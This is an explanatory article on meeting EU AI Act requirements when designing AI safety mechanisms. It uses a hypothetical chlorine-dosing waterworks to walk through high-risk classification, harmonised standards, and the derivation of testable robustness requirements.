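# Designing AI Safety Mechanisms to Meet Regulatory Requirements

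## Background: product safety law and systems engineering

A safety mechanism is any technical part of a system intended to prevent or limit harm. In an AI system, it can be a monitor that checks outputs for anomalies, a hard limit on what the system may command, a fallback controller, a log, or a stop function for a human operator. Engineers built such parts into aircraft, chemical plants and railway signalling long before anyone wrote rules for AI. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, now sets detailed design, documentation and testing requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

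Designing AI safety mechanisms that meet regulatory requirements takes knowledge from two fields that developed mostly separately. Product safety law determines whether a product may be sold and who must prove that it is fit for sale. Systems engineering deals with keeping a system of machines, software and people within safe limits while it runs.

### How product safety law works

Older European product directives specified technical details, such as dimensions and test methods, for one type of product at a time. Legislators took years to negotiate these details, which became outdated as soon as the technology changed. In 1985 the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, agreed on a "new approach". Legislation would state only essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve to protect people, and standards bodies would work out the technical means.

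The AI Act follows this pattern. Article 15, for instance, calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figure. The figures and test methods are meant to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that give technical form to legal requirements. According to its published answers on AI standards, the European Commission requests these standards from the recognised standards organisations. For AI, the drafting falls to JTC 21, a joint committee that two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

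The citation matters more than the publication because it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that a system that follows the cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to show that the system does not comply. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to provisions of the Act, and the presumption applies only to the provisions listed there. Following a standard remains voluntary. A provider (whoever places an AI system on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name) may prove compliance another way, but it then has to argue from the wording of the Act alone.

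Before releasing a system, the provider must have proof that it meets the requirements, which is produced through a conformity assessment. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the provider runs the assessment itself, checking its own quality management system and technical documentation against the requirements. In other cases, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, examines the evidence. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Because these steps must come before the sale, a provider can break the law even if its system has never hurt anyone.

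### An accident in which no part failed

Systems engineers have a different starting point, which they often illustrate with the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The spacecraft's legs carried sensors to detect contact with the ground, so that the software could shut down the descent engines on landing. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could produce a brief false signal. The software stored that signal and, when the touchdown logic became active at 40 metres, treated it as a landing and cut the engines. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

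The review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory judged this the most probable cause, but could not be certain because the spacecraft sent back no data during its descent. If the board was right, the sensors behaved as such sensors normally do, the engines shut down on command, and the software followed its written requirements, which did not mention the false signals. An inspector who checked each part against its specification would have passed them all. Better parts would not have helped either, because a more reliable engine would also have shut down on command.

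On this view, safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how the parts interact. Engineers maintain it through control (someone or something acts to keep the system within limits) and feedback (information about the system's actual state arrives in time to correct the action).

### Two meanings of "system-theoretic"

Writers on AI safety use "system-theoretic" for two bodies of work that share this outlook and much of its vocabulary but are otherwise quite different.

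One is the mathematical theory of dynamic systems. It describes a system by a state that changes over time under the influence of a controller. In about the simplest possible case, let $x_k$ be the deviation from the desired value at step $k$ and $u_k$ the correction the controller applies:

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + u_k$$

Here $a$ is the share of the deviation that would remain after one step if the controller did nothing. If the controller responds in proportion to what it measures, $u_k = -K x_k$, the deviation follows $x_{k+1} = (a-K)\,x_k$. The loop is stable, meaning the deviation dies out, exactly when $a-K$ lies between −1 and 1. With $a = 0.5$, the process halves any deviation by itself. Adding a controller with $K = 0.3$ leaves only a fifth of the deviation after each step, so the controller helps. With $K = 2$ the factor is −1.5, so the deviation changes sign and grows by half at every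 step. The process is stable alone, and the controller is a single multiplication with nothing in it that can break, so the instability exists only in the loop and cannot be found by examining the two parts in isolation.

Two further ideas from this theory, robustness and observers, matter for safety mechanisms. A property is robust if it holds despite errors in the model or disturbances from outside. The controller with $K = 0.3$ stays stable for any $a$ between −0.7 and 1.3, so it tolerates a considerable error in the engineer's estimate of $a$. An observer is an algorithm that estimates a state that no sensor measures directly. It runs a copy of the model alongside the real process and corrects the copy using the difference between the predicted and measured outputs.

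This tradition's strength is that it produces theorems, but they are about a mathematical model of the system and guarantee the system's real behavior only if the model is accurate enough. For a neural network acting in an open environment, such a model may not exist.

The other body of work is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out in a 2004 article and then in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). STAMP explains accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints. A part failure is one of several ways this can happen. The analyst draws a control structure, a map of who or what controls what, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. It typically runs from legislators and regulators at the top, through company management and operators, down to automated controllers and the physical process. Every controller,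 human or machine, relies on a model of the state of what it controls. Accidents happen when that model is wrong, when feedback is missing or late, or when nobody is responsible for an important constraint.

For the lander, the constraint is that the engines must keep running until the craft is on the ground. The software's model of the state was wrong because it recorded a landing that had not happened. STAMP also examines the level above, the engineering organisation, where what some people knew about the leg sensors never became a requirement for the people who wrote the software. Equations of motion cannot represent that kind of failure. Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), turns the same reasoning into a procedure that engineers can apply before an accident.

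A stability proof does not show whether the operator received any training, and a STAMP analysis produces constraints and accident scenarios but neither a proof nor a probability. Critics consider the missing probability a serious gap because a company with a limited budget has to rank its risks. Leveson replies that the probabilities people assign to software errors and management decisions are largely guesses, and that multiplying them gives false comfort. Both arguments have merit, and the disagreement starts to matter in practice when a regulator asks for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, because a list of scenarios is hard to compare with a threshold.

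The AI Act falls between the part-by-part view and the systems view. It regulates whole systems and requires risk management throughout their lifetime. But it defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function or one "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" people or property. The second half of that definition describes broken parts, so it doesn't fit well with an accident like the lander's, in which every part was in working order.

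### From requirement to design constraint

Product safety law and systems engineering share the idea of a design constraint, a condition that every acceptable design must satisfy, whatever else it optimises. Treating safety as one more quantity to weigh can lead to a different design.

Suppose a firm is choosing between two self-driving warehouse trucks. Truck A moves 100 pallets an hour and stops within 0.4 metres, while Truck B moves 140 pallets an hour and needs 0.7 metres. If the firm scores each truck by its pallets per hour minus 50 points per metre of stopping distance, A gets 80 and B gets 105, so the firm buys B. A penalty above about 133 points per metre would put A ahead, but a truck that moved 200 pallets an hour and also needed 0.7 metres could still outscore it. Under any fixed penalty, a large enough gain in performance can outweigh the added danger.

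If the law requires a stop within 0.5 metres, the firm cannot choose Truck B, however high its throughput. The firm picks the design $d$ with the highest performance $J(d)$ among those with $g(d) \le 0$, where $g(d)$ is the stopping distance minus 0.5. In the weighted version, it maximised $J(d) - \lambda\,g(d)$ over all available designs, where $\lambda$ is the penalty.

When several requirements are constraints, a design must satisfy all of them, and there may be no available design that does. An engineer who instead weighs the requirements against each other always finds a best compromise. Under constraints, the engineer may have to report that no available design will do, and the firm then changes the technology, narrows the intended purpose or does not release the product.

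Whoever chose the 0.5-metre threshold traded safety against cost. With a constraint, legislators, standards committees or the provider's own risk managers make that trade-off earlier and in general terms, and the sales department cannot reopen it for each product. A constraint needs a definite threshold, because a word like "appropriate" does not settle which trucks comply. Much therefore depends on whether the standards that are supposed to supply the thresholds exist.

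### When the duties apply

Most of the standards meant to support the EU AI Act do not exist yet, and their absence has already delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

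Sources disagree about when the legislators adopted this amendment. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The official text from the Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, so 29 May is probably a mistake for 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

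Its recitals, the opening paragraphs that state a law's reasons, give two causes for the postponement. Standards and the alternatives to them, such as common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), arrived late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. According to the European Union's text, keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs by more than the benefit of doing so. Without a standard, each company has to decide alone what "appropriate" robustness is, build to that reading, and then find out whether the authority in each country agrees. However, the postponement also means that the people whom the duties are meant to protect wait another 16 months in one case and 12 in the other.

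The new dates are fixed. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have linked the start of the duties to a decision that enough supporting standards and guidance were available, with the present dates as the latest start. The legislators dropped that link, and the final recitals only call on the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time". If the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them unless the legislators amend the Act a second time.

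### Which standards exist

The standards may well be late again. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. It updated the request in June 2025 with a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed. Part of the difficulty was that the committees began drafting against a text that legislators were still changing. In its later request, the Commission acknowledges that the first one addressed a proposal for a regulation.

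The request covers ten areas:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after release
- conformity assessment

One of the ten has a cited standard, EN 18286:2026, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first published standard in support of the Act and as part of a wider suite. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates its adoption by the standards bodies to 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, so it gives a presumption of conformity. The other standards, including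 the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, were still in development in October 2026.

Many companies already follow ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard on AI management systems. However, the European Commission considers that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires, so it requested a new one.

EN 18286 is less useful for designing a monitor or a stop function than its status suggests, because it covers the provider's quality management system. That system is a set of internal procedures for tasks such as approving designs, testing and handling complaints, and the Act deals with it in Article 17. The requirements on the AI system itself are in Articles 8 to 15, and no cited standard covers them.

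Some of the product laws listed in Annex I let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards throughout. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, as revised by the European Union's amending regulation, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Unless enough of these are available before August 2028, manufacturers that could previously skip the outside assessment will need one. The amending regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards that would let a company satisfy the AI Act and the older product laws together, which adds to the standards committees' workload.

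Who writes the standards is also in dispute. Once cited, a standard largely decides what compliance means in practice, yet private bodies draft it in meetings that outsiders cannot follow. A complainant took this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, and asked for the technical committees' minutes and working documents to be made public and for a better balance of societal interests in the drafting. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho responded by calling on the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). The general rules may change as well. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one under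 which it requests standards.

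## Deciding which legal duties apply to the system and its safety mechanisms

A hypothetical waterworks, the dosing plant, disinfects a city's drinking water with chlorine. The concentration must stay between 0.2 and 5 milligrams per litre, because too little leaves germs alive and too much can make people ill. An AI controller sets the dose every ten minutes, and a second AI system, the monitor, looks for anomalies. A software company sells both under its own name. Before its engineers design either system to comply with the AI Act, they need to know whether the Act's high-risk duties cover the controller, the monitor, both or neither.

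Article 6 of the Act sets the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission reads that article and give many examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and they predate the amendments of July 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines.

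### Intended purpose

The duties cover only AI systems, meaning systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. An anomaly detector trained on past plant data is an AI system, but a switch that closes a valve at 5 mg per litre is not, because it applies a rule an engineer wrote.

The provider then has to establish the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. According to the European Commission, a clause excluding high-risk uses does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. The Commission also treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status, so having an operator confirm every dose does not change the controller's classification.

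### The product route

An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product.

The July amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A part still qualifies if it serves a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous, but it now serves a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

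A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, convenience and similar functions. A new paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission illustrates the two alternatives with an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance to burn efficiently. This is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only reduce comfort or waste money. The new definition keeps this failure test, so it has narrowed the category less than the recitals of the amending regulation suggest when they present it as a way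 to stop the category from spreading too far.

### Machinery and road vehicles

For products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply alongside the older product law. For products in Section B, little of the Act applies under Article 2(2) beyond the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and the articles that amend the sector laws. An AI safety component in a Section B product can therefore be classified as high-risk under the Act while its design duties come from another law.

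The July amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament and Council, these requirements must reflect the AI Act's design requirements and its rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Until machinery law has its own standards for AI, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards also gets a presumption of conformity under machinery law. A maker of robot arms can therefore expect similar duties, but their final wording is not yet available.

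Road vehicles were in Section B from the start. This matters because control theorists often demonstrate their safety methods on cars, for instance with a cruise controller that must keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Under type-approval law, a national authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. The AI Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. According to the recitals, the sector laws are expected to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", whereas machinery has a fixed date.

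A proof that a cruise controller keeps its distance may be excellent evidence for a type-approval authority, but it does not show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, which does not bind the carmaker directly. By contrast, the European Commission lists AI that adjusts traffic lights to traffic conditions as a high-risk use under Annex III of the Act.

### The listed uses and their exemptions

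Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including water supply, road traffic, energy and digital networks. The dosing plant falls under this route, assuming no Annex I law requires an outside assessment of its equipment.

The Commission reads point 2 as applying only if the user is a critical entity, meaning an organisation that a member state has identified as such under the EU directive on the resilience of critical entities. The dosing plant's operator is a critical entity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same AI system falls outside point 2 when an undesignated organisation uses it. A small town's waterworks could therefore run an identical monitor with no high-risk duties. The supplier may not know which customers are designated,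 because customers need not disclose it and can instead require a compliant system in their tender documents.

A provider can still exempt a system under Article 6(3) if the system only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
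- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people cannot use these exemptions. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot argue separately that its system is harmless in practice. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The dosing plant's monitor detects deviations, but in a running machine, so the third exemption does not apply. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemptions to be of little use for infrastructure generally, because a part that directly protects infrastructure does more than a supporting task.

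### Who counts as the provider

Most of the design duties fall on the provider. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments left the definition of "provider" unchanged. The definition also covers a company that has someone else develop the system, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. For the dosing plant, the software company is the provider and the waterworks is the deployer, but a waterworks that trained its own monitor would be both.

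Under Article 25, another company can later become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The July amendments require the original provider to give the new provider the documentation, known failure modes and technical access it needs. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

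### Classifying the monitor

The monitor is meant to protect the people who drink the water, so it appears to fulfil a safety function. The European Commission counts detecting abnormal behaviour in the operation of infrastructure as a safety function. Its examples of high-risk AI systems for water are an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

The monitor is probably high-risk, although the draft guidelines require a safety component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and an overdose of chlorine may not damage the pipes. Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, treats "the health and safety of persons and property" as an alternative to physical integrity. The sewage example also concerns what is in the water.

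The case is weaker if the monitor can only alert an operator. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, classifies an anomaly detector for electricity grids as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if its findings go to an operator for checking, because it then merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Both descriptions could fit the same product. The Service Desk also places a system that warns of impending outages outside the high-risk category, partly because it cannot act by itself.

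### Classifying the controller

The argument that the controller is not a safety component also rests on recital 55, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect but are "not necessary" for the system to function. The plant needs something to set the dose, so on this reading the controller is part of the plant's ordinary operation and only the monitor is a safety component.

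This distinction was deliberate. Digital Watch's *The AI Act’s fine line on critical infrastructure*, written while Parliament was still working on the Act, describes members' efforts to separate management systems from safety components. Under the Commission's draft, which follows the same approach, an AI system in critical infrastructure counts as a safety component only if it performs a safety function. Systems that merely optimise do not qualify.

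However, the argument has several weak points. If staff can set the dose by hand, the plant can function without the AI controller, so the controller may not be "necessary". Removing the manual mode would therefore strengthen the supplier's argument. The controller's purpose is also hard to separate from health, because waterworks add chlorine to kill germs. And the Commission treats the AI in its traffic-light example as high-risk, even though that AI controls the junction rather than protecting it.

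After the July amendments, the controller is more likely than not to be high-risk, mainly because of paragraph 1b. Under that paragraph, an AI system "shall qualify" as a safety component if its malfunction would endanger health, as it would if the controller stopped dosing or dosed at 20 mg per litre. The exclusion in paragraph 1a applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", so it covers the listed uses as well as products, and the exception in paragraph 1b should too. The Commission may still argue, possibly in its final guidelines, that recital 55 gives "safety component" a narrower meaning for infrastructure, but a recital can only help interpret an unclear article and cannot override a clear one.

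An independent safeguard could change how the system is classified. Under the draft guidelines, providers should consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. If a fixed cut-off reliably stops every dangerous dose, a fault in the controller may no longer endanger anyone. To rely on the cut-off, the supplier has to know which faults it would miss, so the supplier needs at least a rough hazard analysis before it can finish classifying the system.

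Given the uncertainty, the supplier should design both parts to meet the high-risk requirements. This may create some unnecessary paperwork, but if the supplier treats the controller as exempt and is wrong, it may have to rebuild a system that customers already use.

### Whether the law discourages AI monitors

If the controller is outside the high-risk category, either because the recital 55 argument succeeds or because a fixed cut-off makes its faults harmless, the supplier has no high-risk duties unless it adds an AI monitor. If it adds one, it must manage risks, check data, keep logs, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, even though the monitor's only purpose is to make the plant safer.

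The supplier can avoid this by leaving the monitor out. Letting the monitor send alerts but not stop the pump might also keep it outside the category, but in an emergency, badly dosed water could then keep flowing until someone reads the alarm. At older plants, there is another reason to hesitate before adding a monitor. Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply generally stay outside them until their design changes significantly, and a new monitor could count as such a change.

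It is reasonable to require evidence that a monitor works, chiefly because people rely on it. Operators who trust a monitor tend to check less themselves, so one that misses overdoses can leave the plant less safe than it was with no monitor. A monitor that raises false alarms can cut off a city's water. The Act also does not apply to conventional monitors, and the Commission's approach to backups gives suppliers a reason to install them.

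This reply justifies regulating the monitor, but not exempting the controller beside it, which can poison the same people. Paragraph 1b largely resolves this problem. If the controller is high-risk anyway, a supplier that leaves out the monitor saves the cost of assessing one more part but is still subject to the high-risk rules. The rules therefore discourage suppliers from including a monitor mainly at plants whose controller is outside the high-risk category. The incentive to make a monitor advisory is more worrying, and the Commission could reduce it by treating all monitors that staff rely on for safety the same way.

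The supplier's main options compare as follows:

| Option | Likely legal position | Main engineering weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional monitor with fixed limits | The monitor is not an AI system; the controller may leave the category if the limits catch every dangerous fault | Misses faults that keep the readings in range, such as a drifting sensor |
| Separate AI monitor | Both parts are probably high-risk, the monitor less clearly if it only alerts staff | May fail on conditions absent from its training data |
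| One AI system that doses and checks itself | The whole system is probably high-risk | One fault can corrupt both the dose and the check |

The recital 55 argument would favour the integrated system, because a check built into the controller becomes part of what the plant needs to function. This would reward the design in which the check is least independent of the dose. Paragraph 1b removes most of this advantage.

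Splitting a system to avoid the duties is risky because the European Commission assesses split architectures as a whole when their combined purpose is a listed use. However, much of the Commission's wording concerns decisions about individual people and is hard to apply to a chlorine pump. A supplier can combine a fixed cut-off that catches large errors with a separate AI monitor that looks for subtler ones.

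### Errors at this step

Classification errors often go unnoticed until someone asks for evidence. A supplier that classifies the plant as a single item may overlook the monitor, then find during the conformity assessment that it has no separate test results for the monitor. If the supplier promises overdose prevention in its brochure but lists only chlorine savings in the technical file, a market surveillance authority can use the brochure to establish the intended purpose. The supplier then has a high-risk system on the market without a risk management file.

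Engineers who work from the 2024 text of the Act, or treat the draft guidelines as final, may leave the controller out. When a lawyer or an authority corrects this, the controller may need logs and override functions that its software has no room for. A team that copies its legal requirements from a paper about cars may prepare evidence for the wrong law and authority.

Mistakes about who the provider is tend to surface after an accident. A waterworks that built its own monitor may assume that the controller's supplier holds the technical documentation, when the supplier has never seen the monitor. A supplier that designs only for waterworks not designated as critical entities may lose a tender when a critical entity demands compliance.

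Some suppliers make the opposite mistake and treat every safety mechanism as high-risk AI, including the fixed cut-off. They spend money on documents that the Act does not require, and they may drop the cut-off when the budget runs short.

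## Turning legal provisions into design requirements

The supplier of the dosing plant has decided to treat both the controller and the monitor as high-risk, so its engineers have to meet the Act's requirements as worded. The first sentence of Article 15(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a high-risk AI system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. The engineers can't use that sentence directly as a design requirement, because no test result would show that a system had failed it.

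A common mistake is to copy a legal provision word for word into the requirements document. The document then looks complete, and a reviewer can trace every line to the law. But the programmer who writes the fault handling and the tester who checks it must each guess what the provision means, and they may guess differently without noticing.

### From a legal sentence to a test

The following procedure avoids this:

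1. Isolate a single duty, and note who or what must satisfy it and under which conditions.
2. Decide whether it constrains the system's behaviour, the provider's process or the evidence the provider must keep.
3. Fix an interpretation of the open words and record the reason.
4. Choose a measure and a threshold.
5. Name an owner, the person who has to make sure the requirement is met.
6. Link the requirement to a test, or to a review if it concerns a process or a document.

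For step 1, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) developed repeatable rules in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. They started from an international standard that breaks a requirement into a condition, a subject, a modal verb, an action and a constraint on the action. Each "shall" or "must" begins a separate duty, and each item in a lettered list inherits the subject and verb of the sentence above it. They found 111 candidates in Articles 8 to 15 and removed 24, leaving 87 requirements. They excluded permissions worded with "may", statements about the Commission, other bodies or the Act itself, sentences that only introduce a list, and the whole of Article 8.

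Removing the permissions prevents readers from mistaking them for requirements. Under Article 15(4), robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", so a backup is one lawful way to make a system resilient, but it is not required. Removing Article 8 is riskier. The article adds no duty of its own, but it makes all the others depend on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and an engineer who works only from the list of 87 loses that context.

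Four raters then sorted the requirements into 27 that address a risk specific to AI, 40 that prescribe a process and 20 that call for documentation. The raters all worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements belonged in the AI-risk group. Their categories also differ from those in step 2. They counted most of Article 12's logging duties as process because the provider has to establish and maintain a logging capability, even though someone still has to program the logs. The table gives Schnitzer and colleagues' counts for four articles that shape safety mechanisms and shows where the duties end up in the dosing plant.

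| Article | Requirements found | Where they land in the design |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18, all process | Risk file and test plan, which determine the mechanisms the plant needs |
| 12, record-keeping | 8: 7 process, 1 documentation | Automatic logs in the controller and the monitor |
| 14, human oversight | 12: 8 AI risk, 4 process | Operator's display, override and stop function |
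| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8: 6 AI risk, 1 process, 1 documentation | Fault handling, protection against tampering, accuracy figures in the instructions |

### The robustness duty at the dosing plant

Article 15(4) is worded as a requirement on the AI system, but Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for meeting it. The first sentence of Article 15(4) applies to every high-risk system. A later sentence, on feedback loops, applies only to systems that continue to learn after release. The dosing controller does not learn after release, so the engineers mark that sentence "not applicable" and record why, in case a future version does.

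The duty in the first sentence constrains behaviour, but the word "resilient" is open to interpretation. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) suggests splitting the problem into "robustness of what" (the performance that must stay stable) and "robustness to what" (the disturbances it must survive). By contrast, a technical report on neural networks adopted by the European standards bodies describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real plant could demonstrate.

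For the "of what" part, the engineers choose the chlorine concentration in the water leaving the plant, because that is what people drink. They don't use the average accuracy of the controller's dose predictions, since a good yearly average can include a dangerous hour.

For the "to what" part, they begin with a sensor that freezes and keeps sending its last value. That value looks normal, so it never trips a fixed limit on the reading. If it lies below the target, the controller may raise the dose at every step because the reading never reflects the increase. Even if the sensor belongs to the waterworks, the supplier can't exclude the fault on that ground, since Article 15(4) also covers faults in the system's environment. Other faults get their own requirements, and the hazard analysis will probably identify some faults that nobody has thought of yet.

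Stopping the pump would prevent an overdose but would also let the concentration fall below 0.2 mg per litre. The engineers therefore read "resilient" as staying within the range until a person can take over. The waterworks has told them that an operator can reach the manual controls within an hour, which is six control steps. The result is requirement ROB-1:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Article 15(4), first sentence |
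| Requirement | If the outlet chlorine sensor freezes, the dosing system shall keep the concentration at the outlet between 0.2 and 5 mg per litre for the next 60 minutes |
| Measure and threshold | True concentration, from the simulation or a separate instrument; in range for the whole hour in at least 99.9% of faults |
| Reason for the interpretation | Too little and too much chlorine both endanger health; an operator can take over within 60 minutes |
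| Owner | The supplier's head of control engineering |
| Test | Freeze the sensor signal at random moments in a plant simulator, then on a test rig, under steady and fast-changing demand |

ROB-1 names no mechanism. A second sensor, a fallback dose or an alert monitor might each satisfy it, and that choice comes later.

The 99.9% figure is provisional until the supplier decides what risk it will accept, but it must be final before testing starts. Article 9(8) requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 9* page). A supplier that tests first and then adopts whatever figure the system reached has not complied.

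The engineers must still address the words "as possible." If a cheap second sensor would extend the hour to a day, an authority could reasonably ask why the supplier stopped at an hour. The engineers therefore add an evidence requirement, under which the risk file must list each more resilient option they considered and why they rejected it.

### Published methods

*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for safety-critical products, which it describes as the first systematic way to derive technical requirements for each party in a supply chain. The method relies on a quality model, a standardised tree of the properties that make a product good. The researchers started from ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for AI systems, and filled gaps they found in it by adding safety, human oversight, ethical integrity and several data-quality attributes.

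The next step is to map each article of the Act to attributes in the extended model. Article 15, for example, maps to functional correctness, robustness, fault tolerance and resistance, among others, and Article 12 maps to traceability and monitorability. The last step uses design contracts, in which each company guarantees certain properties provided that certain assumptions hold. Those assumptions become technical requirements for the other companies, and each requirement has a named owner.

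Kelly and colleagues tried this for one attribute, explainability, on an invented supply chain for a car component that recognises traffic signs. The provider assumes, for instance, that experts can analyse how the component behaves. Five technical requirements follow, four for the AI developer and one for the company that integrates the system. One is that the model architecture be "well documented" enough for an expert user to understand its inner workings.

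The contracts are the most useful part for the dosing plant. ROB-1 depends on the assumption that the waterworks will respond within 60 minutes, so the supplier should write that response time into its contract with the waterworks and into the instructions for use. If the waterworks later ends its night shift, both sides can see that the guarantee no longer holds.

The mapping helps a team notice a property it has overlooked, but "fault tolerance" is hardly easier to test than "resilient". The researchers acknowledge that important attributes lack precise metrics and that the mapping doesn't measure how fully it covers an article. Their example doesn't set any threshold. They also worked from the text provisionally agreed in December 2023 and chose an example from the car industry, where the Act's design duties do not apply directly.

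Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, went further towards testing. They sorted the Act's duties into eleven groups, split each group into sub-requirements and attached verification activities. An activity is either a control, which checks a procedure or safeguard, or a test, which measures behaviour. Under robustness they list stress testing, drift detection, simulated attacks and fault injection, the kind of test ROB-1 needs.

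The researchers applied the list to an AI system at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Scania's engineers had already tested early models with heavy simulated traffic and crafted attacks. Other entries on the list, such as a fallback to simpler rules, seem to describe work still to be done, and the Scania results don't mention fault injection. A team can use the method to identify which tests to run, but has to decide for itself what counts as passing.

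The newest work automates the translation of legal provisions into requirements. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) presents TERE4AI, a tool that determines a system's risk level from its documentation and uses a language model to write requirements that cite the Act. It produced 250 requirements for two open-source systems, a résumé ranker and a medical image tool. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37. A majority found all 37 correct and complete, 35 clear and 36 specific to the system.

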